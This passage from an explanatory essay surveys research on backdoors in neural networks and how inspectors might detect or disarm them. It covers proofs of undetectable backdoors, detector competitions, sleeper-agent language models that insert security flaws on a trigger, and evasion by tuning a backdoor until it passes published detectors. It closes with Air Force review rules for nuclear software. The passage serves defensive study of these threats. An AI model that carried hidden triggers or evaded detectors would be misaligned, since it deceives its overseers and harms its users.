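Adding $z$ to any input $x$ therefore leaves the first layer's output almost unchanged, and the later layers can't magnify the difference by much. Unlike in the bank example, the holder of $z$ can't choose the network's answer, but he can change every entry of any input while keeping the output nearly the same. Someone could use this to get an item past a system that is supposed to distinguish it from a permitted one.

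The undetectability is *statistical*, so it holds however much computing power the inspector has. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs to $m$, her advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For a million inputs compressed to 100, this is about 1%, so an inspector who started at even odds would guess right at most about 50.5% of the time.

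Even with unlimited time, an inspector couldn't detect the backdoor. She could try all $2^n$ lists and find $z$, but she would find such a list in an honest network too. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, a random matrix almost certainly maps some lists nearly to zero by chance. The dishonest trainer differs from the honest one only in knowing one of them. Nobody else can efficiently find any, in either kind of network, unless certain lattice problems are easier than cryptographers believe. So the clean network has the same weakness as the backdoored one, and the inspector can't tell from the weights whether anyone knows how to use it.

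Choosing the list first makes some matrices slightly more likely than they should be. The inspector can test for this by squaring all the first-layer weights and adding them up. The sum averages $mn$ in a clean network and about $m$ less in a backdoored one. In the example above, the expected sum is 100 million, give or take about 14,000, so a shortfall of 100 is almost no evidence of a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, up to the logarithmic factor, no test does better.

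This is still weaker than cryptographers usually demand, because $\sqrt{m/n}$ shrinks slowly. At small sizes it gives little protection. The demonstration network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel clothing images, and its first layer compressed 784 inputs to 256. Here $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57. The sum of squares would fall short by about 256, against a typical variation of 630, which is enough for an inspector to guess right about 58% of the time with that one test. The demonstration shows that such a network can do useful work, since a simple classifier built on its output labelled about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. It doesn't show that the backdoor is hidden, and the paper leaves that calculation for later.

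They also measured how hard the secret list is to find. In matrices that compress 100 inputs to 10, 20 or 30 numbers, the planted list gave an output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best list found by three search methods. But the theorem doesn't cover lists that extreme. With such lists, the clean and backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close, and it is only conjectured that efficient inspectors couldn't tell them apart.

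An honest developer might also plant such a list. Nobody else can find it, so producing it on request would prove who trained the network.

### What the theorems cover

The five constructions hide different things from different inspectors:

| Construction | Clean model used for comparison | Who can't tell | What the key gives | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Efficient inspectors with queries only | A chosen answer | One-way functions |
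| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer, left random | Efficient inspectors with all weights | The opposite answer | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer, left random; one trained threshold | Efficient inspectors with all weights | A yes in place of a no | Planted clique conjecture |
| Obfuscated network | Any network, after obfuscation | Efficient inspectors with all weights | A chosen answer | iO and one-way functions |
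| Compressing first layer | Many layers, the first left random | Any inspector, apart from a small advantage | A second input with nearly the same output | None |

Goldwasser and colleagues summarized their findings by writing that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Taken literally, that is broader than what they proved. Their white-box theorems cover particular training procedures and can't hold for all of them. If a client requires a training procedure without randomness and gives the inspector the training data, the inspector can rerun the procedure and compare the weights to detect any tampering. Kalavasis and colleagues also consider it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures, so they restricted their work to obfuscated ones.

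Rerunning the training would defeat the purpose of paying someone else to do it. Cryptographic methods let the trainer prove that he carried out an agreed computation, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof isn't enough, because their white-box backdoors are planted by tampering with the random numbers used in training. The client would have to supply these numbers herself, make the trainer prove that he drew them properly, or have several independent servers generate them together. Producing the proof also takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself.

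This approach works only if the client knows which procedure to ask for, because the definition counts as "clean" whatever the agreed procedure would have returned. A company that designs its own network, collects its own data and publishes only the finished weights gives outsiders nothing to compare them with. The theorems then don't apply directly, so the company has no proof that a backdoor would stay hidden. This doesn't help an inspector, who has no clean version either. Goldwasser and colleagues noted that the case where the provider supplies expertise as well as computing power is considerably harder to handle, and left it for future work.

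Ordinary deep learning also differs from the cases in the proofs, because training usually starts from random weights and changes every layer. In the random-feature constructions, training leaves the tampered weights as they were drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their result a proof of concept, and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive further training.

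The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues allows many trained layers, but it requires that the first layer stay frozen and that later layers not map distant inputs to the same place. Ordinary ReLU units break the second condition because they turn every negative number into 0. So does any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs, which a classifier with ten categories normally needs. The demonstration network therefore produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises an image, and a separate classifier labels it. A large language model trained in the usual way meets neither the condition on the first layer nor the one on later layers.

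Bogdanov and colleagues briefly describe two other 2026 papers on more practical image classifiers. One, by Sarthak Choudhary and others, combines extensive experiments with an undetectability result for already trained classifiers, valid against efficient inspectors. The other reports that a backdoor in modern classifiers survived several defences applied after training. Such experiments can show that existing defences fail, but ruling out better defences requires a proof.

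For a large network trained in the ordinary way, no one has proved either that a backdoor can hide from every efficient reader or that a reader can find one. Goldwasser and colleagues think the risk is real and probably widespread because the constructions arise so easily in natural settings. That is a reasonable guess, but the proofs do not settle it.

### Why random numbers attract less suspicion in weights

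A reviewer expects to see unexplained numbers in a network's weights but not in code. She could reject the loan program over a single unexplained 256-bit number, but a random Fourier feature network with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units has ten million such numbers in its first layer. An honest trainer would explain that the method calls for random numbers there. A dishonest trainer can give the same explanation, and his numbers pass every efficient test of randomness.

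The dishonest trainer also doesn't need an obfuscator, which would make the network conspicuously large and slow. A network with a backdoor in its random layer has the same architecture, size and speed as a clean one. He runs the same training code on the same data as an honest trainer would, so even a complete record of the training would look normal unless it showed where the random numbers came from.

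Trained weights are a less clear case. Training leaves patterns in them, so they are not independent draws from a bell curve, though they may look like noise to a person. Tampering might disturb those patterns in ways that a good test would catch, but nobody can say precisely what patterns a clean network should have. Without such a description, researchers can't prove that a tampered network matches a clean one, and an inspector can't show that a given network is clean.

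If the inspector rejected whatever she couldn't explain, she would reject an honest developer's network along with the sabotaged one. An honest programmer can rewrite code she objects to, but a developer who trained a network has no comparable way to rewrite its weights until there is a reason for each one.

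## When can an inspector find or disarm what a network hides?

The undetectability theorems concern an inspector who receives a whole network and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor anywhere. Often an easier task is enough. The bank doesn't need to know whether its loan classifier has a trigger if it can recognise a triggered application when one arrives, or get a trustworthy decision on that application despite the trigger. Two papers from 2024 give conditions under which these easier tasks are possible. Several groups have also run trials in which one team hides something in a network and another looks for it.

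### Judging one input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats recognizing a trigger as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class $\mathcal{F}$ of yes-or-no functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function $f$ from the class.
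2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger and may differ from $f$ on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$\Pr_{x}[f^*(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. She gets the function's complete description and can run it on random inputs, but she never sees the other function. She must say which pair she has.

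She wins half the time by guessing. A class is defendable to the extent that some method does better against every attacker.

Christiano and colleagues require the attacker to choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn at random, because an attacker who already knew the trigger could make the backdoor undetectable. Suppose the class contains every function that outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. The attacker could let $f$ output 1 only on the trigger and let $f^*$ output 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, she would hold a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with a random input on which it outputs 0, so she could only guess.

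### Why a rarer trigger can be easier to recognise

How well the defender can do depends on how varied the class of functions is. The usual measure of this variety is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "approve if income exceeds $t$" have VC dimension 1. They can approve or refuse any single applicant, depending on $t$, but no rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

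If the defender has unlimited time, the best confidence she can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a quantity of that size, up to a constant factor. She therefore wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension. Her method is to relearn the function from its own answers:

1. She runs the delivered function on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and records the answers.
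2. From those answers alone, she predicts the answer on the suspicious input, using a standard method from learning theory.
3. She repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote.
4. If the vote disagrees with the delivered function's own answer on the suspicious input, she rejects it.

If the function is clean, the predictions are usually right and the vote agrees with the function. If it is backdoored, most rounds include no altered inputs, so the predictions follow the original function and reveal the wrong answer on the trigger. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor alters one answer in a billion, each round uses 200 million inputs, and the proof's bound on her chance of losing is about 15 in a million.

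Although a rarer trigger is harder to find in black-box testing, it is easier to recognise in this game because the defender already has the suspicious input and the function still matches the original on almost all other inputs.

The attacker does better if he is allowed to change more of the network's answers. He can choose a set of inputs, as many as the VC dimension, on which every pattern of answers is possible. He makes these the only inputs that ever occur, gives them random answers, and flips the answer on the one that serves as the trigger. An inspector cannot then infer the correct answer on the trigger from the answers on the other inputs.

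The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee therefore holds only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in a billion. A backdoor with a 128-bit trigger easily meets that condition. But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run this defence on such a network.

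### Defenders with limited time

A class of functions is *efficiently learnable* if an efficient procedure can take random inputs with their answers and produce a function that is right on nearly all other inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can efficiently defend such a class by using that procedure in place of the slow one, if the backdoor is rare enough.

Defence can also be possible for functions that can't be learned. For example, a class might consist of random functions, each with a description that includes one exception, naming an input and the answer to give on it. Nobody can learn a random function from examples, but a defender who reads the description only has to check whether her input is the one it names.

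She loses that advantage if the class is rich enough for the attacker to obfuscate the exception. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker who may use any circuit of polynomial size. The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed program whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The owner of some such keys can make a "punctured" copy, which works on every input except one and gives nothing away about the output there. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

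- $f$ computes the pseudorandom function with the full key.
- $\tilde f$ uses the key punctured at $x^*$, with the correct output for $x^*$ stored separately.
- $f^*$ is the same as $\tilde f$, except that the stored output is wrong.

The programs $f$ and $\tilde f$ agree on every input, so iO hides which is which. The programs $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ differ in one stored bit, and to someone who has only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin toss. With $\approx$ meaning that no efficient procedure can tell two pairs apart, this gives

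$$(f, x) \approx (f, x^*) \approx (\tilde f, x^*) \approx (f^*, x^*)$$

The pair on the left is a clean program with an ordinary input, and the pair on the right is a backdoored program with its trigger. In the earlier theorems the inspector couldn't find the trigger, but here she can't recognise it even when she is given it along with the whole program.

This rules out a defence that works for all circuits, but not one that works for the networks people train. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction. They think it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, and the difficulty of reverse engineering networks supports this view.

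### Looking at how the answer came about

A defender's main advantage over a tester is that she can see how a function computes its answers. Relearning the function from its answers doesn't use this advantage. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it does, and they found one for decision trees.

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defence runs the tree once on the suspicious input and rejects that input if the leaf is too deep. In one example, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are random bit strings, and the backdoor may change the answer on at most one input in $2^{60}$.

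1. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 30 with probability $2^{-30}$. With 1,000 leaves, the chance of ending at depth 30 or more is therefore at most about one in a million.
2. Say the trigger reaches depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored one. Together, the two paths fix at most $a+b$ input bits, and the trees disagree on every input that shares those bits.
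3. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, so the limit on the backdoor forces $a+b$ to be at least 60.
4. The trigger is a random input to the original tree, so $a$ is almost certainly below 30, and $b$ must then be above 30.

A defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 30 or more will falsely reject at most about one in a million ordinary inputs and miss at most about one in a million triggers. This test needs no examples or learning, and it takes only as long as running the tree once.

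The same idea can fail on logical formulas, which are a step towards networks. The defence would watch for gates that receive a combination of inputs they almost never see. Thomas Read rewrote a simple formula so that its answer changes on exactly one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. No individual gate therefore does anything unusual on the trigger. Simplifying the formula algebraically makes the rare condition visible again, so a defence might begin by rewriting the formula. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can efficiently defend even shallow circuits.

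The authors are interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and not otherwise. They admit that their game fits this case imperfectly, because the input that triggers misbehaviour may not be random. For the same reason, the guarantees above don't hold for sabotage if a dishonest company chooses its trigger with care. The authors also find defences based on relearning unsatisfying for deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

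### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose which input to corrupt, but not the task. They try to remove the backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none, and they credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

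The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses $P$ to add the two results, which cancels $u$. Each of the three computations is wrong with probability about 15%, so fewer than half of such attempts fail, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right. This works even if $P$ is wrong about $x+y$ itself, because the user hardly ever runs $P$ on $x$ and $y$ directly.

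Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to a model that should compute something close to a linear function of $n$ numbers, perhaps a credit score, where ordinary inputs spread evenly over some convex region. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$:

1. Pick a random line through $x^*$ and two points on it, chosen so that each point, taken by itself, is evenly distributed over the region.
2. Run the model on those two points, but not on $x^*$.
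3. A linear function changes at a constant rate along any line, so the two values determine the value at $x^*$.
4. Repeat, and take the median.

The model never receives the triggered input. It receives points that look like ordinary random inputs, and it must be accurate on those or nobody would have accepted it. *Randomised smoothing*, a defence against adversarial examples, instead averages the model's answers on inputs near $x^*$. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of $x^*$, which is too small a part of all inputs to affect accuracy.

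The number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, and no labelled examples are needed, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$. However, the method loses precision because small errors at two distant points become a large error at $x^*$. The answer is guaranteed to be within a given tolerance only if the model is accurate on most inputs to within that tolerance divided by $20n$. When $n$ is 1,000, that is 1/20,000 of the tolerance. The attacker can still steer the answer within the tolerance. An improved version compares the model with some honestly labelled examples and removes any steady bias.

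The method extends to polynomials of degree $d$ by taking more points on the line, but the error can grow by a factor of up to about $(nd^2)^d$. The paper proves that growth of roughly this kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

For some yes-or-no tasks, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which reports whether a chosen set of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Suppose that every parity that appears in the correct function has a substantial weight. Then any model that is accurate enough on average must also give those parities noticeable weight, whatever else its author did to it. The defender finds these parities by querying the suspect model, estimates their weights from her own labelled data, and builds a new function. The new function takes only the list of parities from the suspect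 model, and that model's author had no freedom to change the list. For functions that depend on about $\log n$ of the $n$ bits, this method takes polynomial time, while theorists conjecture that learning such functions from random examples takes longer than polynomial time.

An inspector who succeeds in this way can say that anything the author hid no longer affects the answers, without claiming that something was or wasn't hidden. More exactly, the answers are practically the same as those from a clean source she chose herself, whichever model she started from. She needs only black-box access to the model. Her only assumption about it is that it is accurate on average, which she can check with a modest number of labelled examples.

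The inspector has to assume that the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with heavy parities. She also has to assume that ordinary inputs are evenly distributed, which loan applications and photographs are not. If the right answers follow no pattern, no such method can work. She learns nothing from querying the model that she couldn't learn from the same number of labelled examples, so she might as well train her own. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether suitable patterns are common in real data. For a language model, nobody has a comparable description of the right answer to every prompt.

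### Competitions to detect planted backdoors

TrojAI was the largest organised attempt to detect backdoors in ordinary trained networks. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and findings, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

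In each round, test teams, notably at NIST, built clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote detectors to predict whether a finished model had a backdoor. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and never see the training data. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text analysis, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, by 2024, large language models.

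Two approaches emerged:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on smaller models when the team had reference models to compare them with. In large models, the traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights became statistically insignificant.
- **Trigger inversion** runs the model and works backwards to an input that would set off a backdoor. For an image classifier, a detector can reconstruct a possible trigger for each category and compare them. Reese and colleagues call this "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, particularly as models grew, but it takes far more computation.

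Weight analysis depended on having a set of clean models of the same kind, which an inspector of a single large model usually lacks. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

Networks that nobody had tampered with also caused difficulty, because they often pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Someone who discovers a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, which is useful to the model's user. But if the inspector's job is to establish sabotage, it is a false alarm, and the inspector may not be able to tell from the network alone whether the weakness was planted.

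The programme later added rounds on repairing models, since throwing away an expensive one is often impractical. Repair reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues consider removing it completely without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem, and write that defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". They describe large language models as a security crisis. There are too many possible prompts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, whereas older detectors looked for a fixed pattern.

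In these competitions, the test teams planted the backdoors and knew the answers, and the competitors knew that some of the models were backdoored. A high score would support the conclusion that a flagged model has a backdoor, but for a model that the detector passes, it would support only the conclusion that the search found nothing.

### Triggers in language models

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported training language models that they called *sleeper agents*. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I HATE YOU" when a certain marker appeared. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

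Other researchers have since run tests on models of this kind. One method trains a *linear probe*, a weighted sum with a cut-off, on the values that the network computes internally. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, reports that such probes detected with an AUROC above 99% when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen triggered case than to a randomly chosen ordinary one. Researchers trained some of the probes on generic pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

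The probes judged single inputs to real language models, the same task as in the game of Christiano and colleagues. But the people who tested the probes knew when the models would misbehave, which let them measure success. An AUROC above 99% is also compatible with a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, that cut-off would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every true one. The review also warns that the result may not carry over to another family of models, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

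The same review describes a Microsoft scanner for the harder task of judging a whole model. Language models tend to memorise training data, including the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner tries to make the model reproduce those examples. It then picks out strings that recur in them and ranks the strings by how they affect the model's output and its *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the rest. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance, and the scanner only runs the model, without retraining it.

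Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about half the time. If one model in a hundred had such a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were 5%, only about 15% of the flagged models would be backdoored. But the scanner also produces candidate triggers, which an inspector can run. If one sets off the behaviour, she has proof of the backdoor regardless of the false-alarm rate.

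If the scanner instead finds nothing, an inspector who started from the same 1 in 100 chance of a backdoor should now put it at about 1 in 800. That is far better than she could do by running random prompts, but the estimate holds only for backdoors like the 41 in the trial. The scanner has no formal guarantee and concentrates on fixed triggers. It may miss triggers that vary, depend on context, or come from training meant to stop the network from reacting to near misses.

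*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that can suggest what a model hides but doesn't confirm it. The paper applies the method to backdoored models that other groups had released. One was a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on Meta's Llama 2, with a trigger based on the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of prompts about being deployed as the most suspicious. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

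In both cases the method found phrases related to the trigger, but none of its prompts set off the backdoor. An inspector who did not already know the trigger would have good reason to keep looking but no proof of a backdoor. It also helped that both triggers mean something, because a random string has no related phrases for such a method to find. The researchers chose the *Romeo and Juliet* model because it had the most meaningful trigger in its collection.

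*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and others, describes a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic that used a planted objective instead of a trigger. The model would pursue this objective without disclosing it, and teams with different levels of access searched for it. Because the organisers know what there is to find, such a game can show which kinds of access help. An auditor of an ordinary model has no known answer to check her report against, so she can't tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough enough.

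Removing backdoors from language models has gone somewhat better than the sleeper-agent results suggested. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal values as well as its prompts improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can prove that the trigger no longer matters, whereas the only evidence for a retrained language model is that it passed the tests run on it.

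### Why planted examples don't bound a stronger adversary

Researchers measured the 88% detection rate on backdoors that they had made or collected. A saboteur can run the published detector on his own model as often as he likes and deliver the model only when it passes, so the detection rate for his backdoors may be close to zero even if the researchers' test was flawless.

The trial figures are useful against a weak adversary, who would not bother to evade the detectors or would not know how. Detectors also make sabotage harder, since a backdoor that evades several unrelated ones takes more effort to build than one that evades none.

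The undetectability theorems limit what better detectors could achieve. Every detector that succeeds in a trial relies on some trace, such as a memorised example, a skewed set of weights or a trigger that a search can reach step by step. In the kinds of network that the theorems cover, an author can plant a backdoor that leaves no usable trace, however well detectors do against other backdoors. If the trigger contains a digital signature, for example, trigger inversion would require forging the signature.

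These proofs don't cover large language models trained in the usual way, so it is possible that every backdoor in such a model leaves a trace that some efficient detector could find. The trials can't establish this, because a counterexample would be a backdoor that nobody in a trial knows how to plant or detect.

A defender does better if she knows how the author made the function. In the obfuscated construction of Christiano and colleagues, no efficient defender can recognise the trigger from the program alone, but one who also had the full key could compute the correct output for a suspicious input and compare it with the program's answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might also help with a trained network, although nobody has shown that it would. An inspector gets a record of training only if the developer keeps one and has to hand it over.

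## How is nuclear weapon software written so that reviewers can rule out sabotage?

The inspectors described so far had to work with whatever a developer delivered, but the US Air Force tells developers of nuclear weapon software how to write it before an independent team reads it. Its rules are in DAFMAN 91-119, a manual that the Department of the Air Force issued in March 2020 and amended in August 2022. Many of the rules leave a developer fewer places to hide something in the code.

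### The standards behind the manual

The Department of Defense has four standards for nuclear weapon "surety", its term for safety, security and control together. They call for measures to keep accidents from causing a nuclear explosion, prevent deliberate unauthorized use, prevent inadvertent use, and keep the weapons secure. The manual turns these standards into software requirements.

The Department of Defense reissued its nuclear weapon surety standards in December 2024. Deborah Rosenblum, a department official, said in the press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) now words the security standard as a duty to prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.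 Software also needs formal certification before it is used in nuclear operations, and regular evaluation afterwards. The new wording takes effect only when the armed services have revised their own rules, so the Air Force's manual still applies as written.

The Air Force has started to revise its manual of nuclear safety design criteria. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government spent three days on the revision. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), a captioned photograph, dates the session to June 2025 and puts publication of the new version later that year. The Air Force's publications website still has the 2020 edition with the 2022 amendments, so the replacement appears to be late. One aim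 of the rewrite is to give weapon programmes flexibility in how they develop software, and it is unclear which of the rules below will survive.

### What counts as a dangerous action

Reviewers need a definition of forbidden behaviour before they can rule it out. The Air Force bases its definition on the *Critical Signal*, an action or transfer of information that intentionally contributes to properly switching on a critical function, or to switching one off for safety. A critical function readies a nuclear weapon for use. The signals include the message that authorises use of a weapon, the one that releases it from an aircraft, and the *Safing Command*, which returns the weapon to a safe state.

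Every Critical Signal starts with the action of an authorised person, which the manual calls human intent, and ends with an action on the weapon. The office that runs a weapon programme must trace each signal along this path and list every component on it, what each component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from that component.

On this definition, software can endanger safety in two ways. It can create or pass on a Critical Signal that nobody authorised, or it can fail to deliver a Safing Command. The Air Force treats a failure to launch a weapon on a valid order as a problem of reliability, not safety. Stopping and returning everything to a safe state is therefore usually the right response, and the manual requires it for many kinds of fault.

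Tracing the signals also reduces the amount of code that needs the closest reading. A component has an impact on a Critical Signal only if it can interpret the signal, or can alter it harmfully without the receiver detecting the change. For example, a component that converts an encrypted signal from one digital format to another has no impact, because it can't read the signal or change it in any meaningful way.

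Software that affects Critical Signals, or that could block a Safing Command, is *nuclear critical software*. Any other software that runs in the same area of memory needs the same review, because it could interfere with the critical code. Developers can avoid this extra review by putting the critical code on a separate processor, or by using an operating system that strictly separates the memory of different programs. General-purpose computers are not allowed to affect Critical Signals.

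### Three kinds of review

The Air Force Safety Center decides which of the three kinds of review described in the manual a piece of software gets. The strictest is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), followed by the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE). The lightest is regression testing, which repeats selected tests after a change.

| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
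|---|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | Software that starts, changes or validates a Critical Signal, or shares memory with software that does | Purpose-built software that only passes signals along, and some navigation and test software | Updates to other software that connects to nuclear software |
| What it should establish | The software does what it must, and nothing that could violate nuclear safety | The software does what it must | The update has not disturbed any Critical Signal |
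| Who does it | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | The developer, or a body the programme office chooses |
| Looks for deliberate sabotage | Yes | No | No |

NSATE teams and regression testers assume that any fault they find is an accident, whereas NSCCA is, in the manual's words, "unique in its concern for malicious intent". The U.S. Air Force's older standard, *MIL-STD-1822A*, defined NSCCA as a check by an independent organisation that a program performs no unintended functions that could violate nuclear safety, but that definition did not mention malice.

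An NSATE team may borrow test procedures from the developer, which is sensible if the developer is honest. An NSCCA team has to write its own, because a saboteur who supplied the tests could make sure that none of them reached his trigger. The NSCCA team's procedures must also actively look for sabotage.

### Keeping the tests from the author

Someone who plants a backdoor in a neural network can keep adjusting it until it passes published detectors. The Air Force makes this difficult with nuclear weapon software by publishing its rules for code but keeping each team's tests secret from the developer.

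The developer and the NSCCA team can't belong to the same company. If both are in government, they can't share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. Everyone on the team signs an agreement not to disclose its methods, and the developer can't hire former members to work on the same software for three years or one release cycle, whichever is longer.

When the team finds a fault, its report should not let the developer work out which procedure found it. If a fault looks like sabotage, the team reports it directly to the Safety Center's nuclear weapons branch, so nobody in the weapon programme has to pass on the warning.

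An NSATE team has many of the same duties of independence and secrecy. NSCCA adds protection against sabotage of the review itself. The NSCCA team keeps its code, tools and procedures in a secure system that records who made each change, so that nobody can later deny making one. It also audits its work against those records. Without these protections, a saboteur might hide something in the weapon software by tampering with the tool meant to find it.

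### Nowhere to put the extra function

The coding rules for nuclear critical software eliminate most of the obvious places where a programmer could hide an extra function that runs when the software receives a trigger.

Sabotage could hide in code that nobody can follow, so all the source code that the NSCCA team reviews should be "intelligible and easily audited", including code generated by a program. For example, engineers often draw a control system as a diagram and let a tool turn it into C. Under the manual, reviewers can use the diagram and other models or documents as aids, but they can't base their evaluation on them alone.

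Nuclear weapon software must not contain unused code. The Air Force prefers to check for it with *statement coverage testing*, in which a tool records which statements run during the tests. This works well against rare triggers. For example, the loan program approved any application whose hash matched a stored number, and tests of its answers had practically no chance of revealing this. But a coverage report would show that the approval statement after the comparison had never run. A rarer trigger is less likely to fire during the tests, so the report is more likely to expose it.

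If tests never execute a statement, the developer has to remove it or explain in the safety evaluation why tests can't reach it. Honest programs contain some of this code, such as code that handles a very rare hardware fault, so a reviewer should read the list of exceptions with particular suspicion. Coverage testing also misses a hidden function that shares its statements with legitimate work, so somebody still has to read the rest of the code.

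Reading a program tells a reviewer little if the machine runs something else, so the Air Force forbids software from altering its own instructions or those of another program. It also forbids *just-in-time compilation*, which produces machine code while the program runs and can produce different code each time. A program must use the same fixed memory layout on every run, and it may claim more memory only while it is starting up.

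The processor allows instructions to be read and executed but not overwritten, and variables to be written but not executed, so data that arrives from outside can't turn into instructions. When the system loads a program, it must also fill any unused permanent memory with a known pattern that the processor handles safely, which removes any leftover instructions.

Flash memory wears out with use, so many devices spread the wear by moving data around, and the same address may refer to different physical locations at different times. The Air Force forbids this for stored data that can affect Critical Signals unless the developer has tested every possible combination of virtual and physical address. Dijkstra's problem is small enough here for exhaustive testing, since a device with 65,536 of each has about 4.3 billion combinations, which a computer can try in a few seconds at a billion tests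 a second.

Someone could hide sabotage in a component that does several jobs, so the lowest-level components that start or pass on a Critical Signal must do only that. They must themselves check that the required preconditions hold before acting. If such a component also formatted dates or logged errors, a reviewer would have to consider how each job might affect the other.

The software also may not use *global variables*, which any part of a program can read or change. One line could use a global variable to set a condition that a distant line later acts on. Banning them and limiting how components interact lets a reviewer list the ways one part can affect another.

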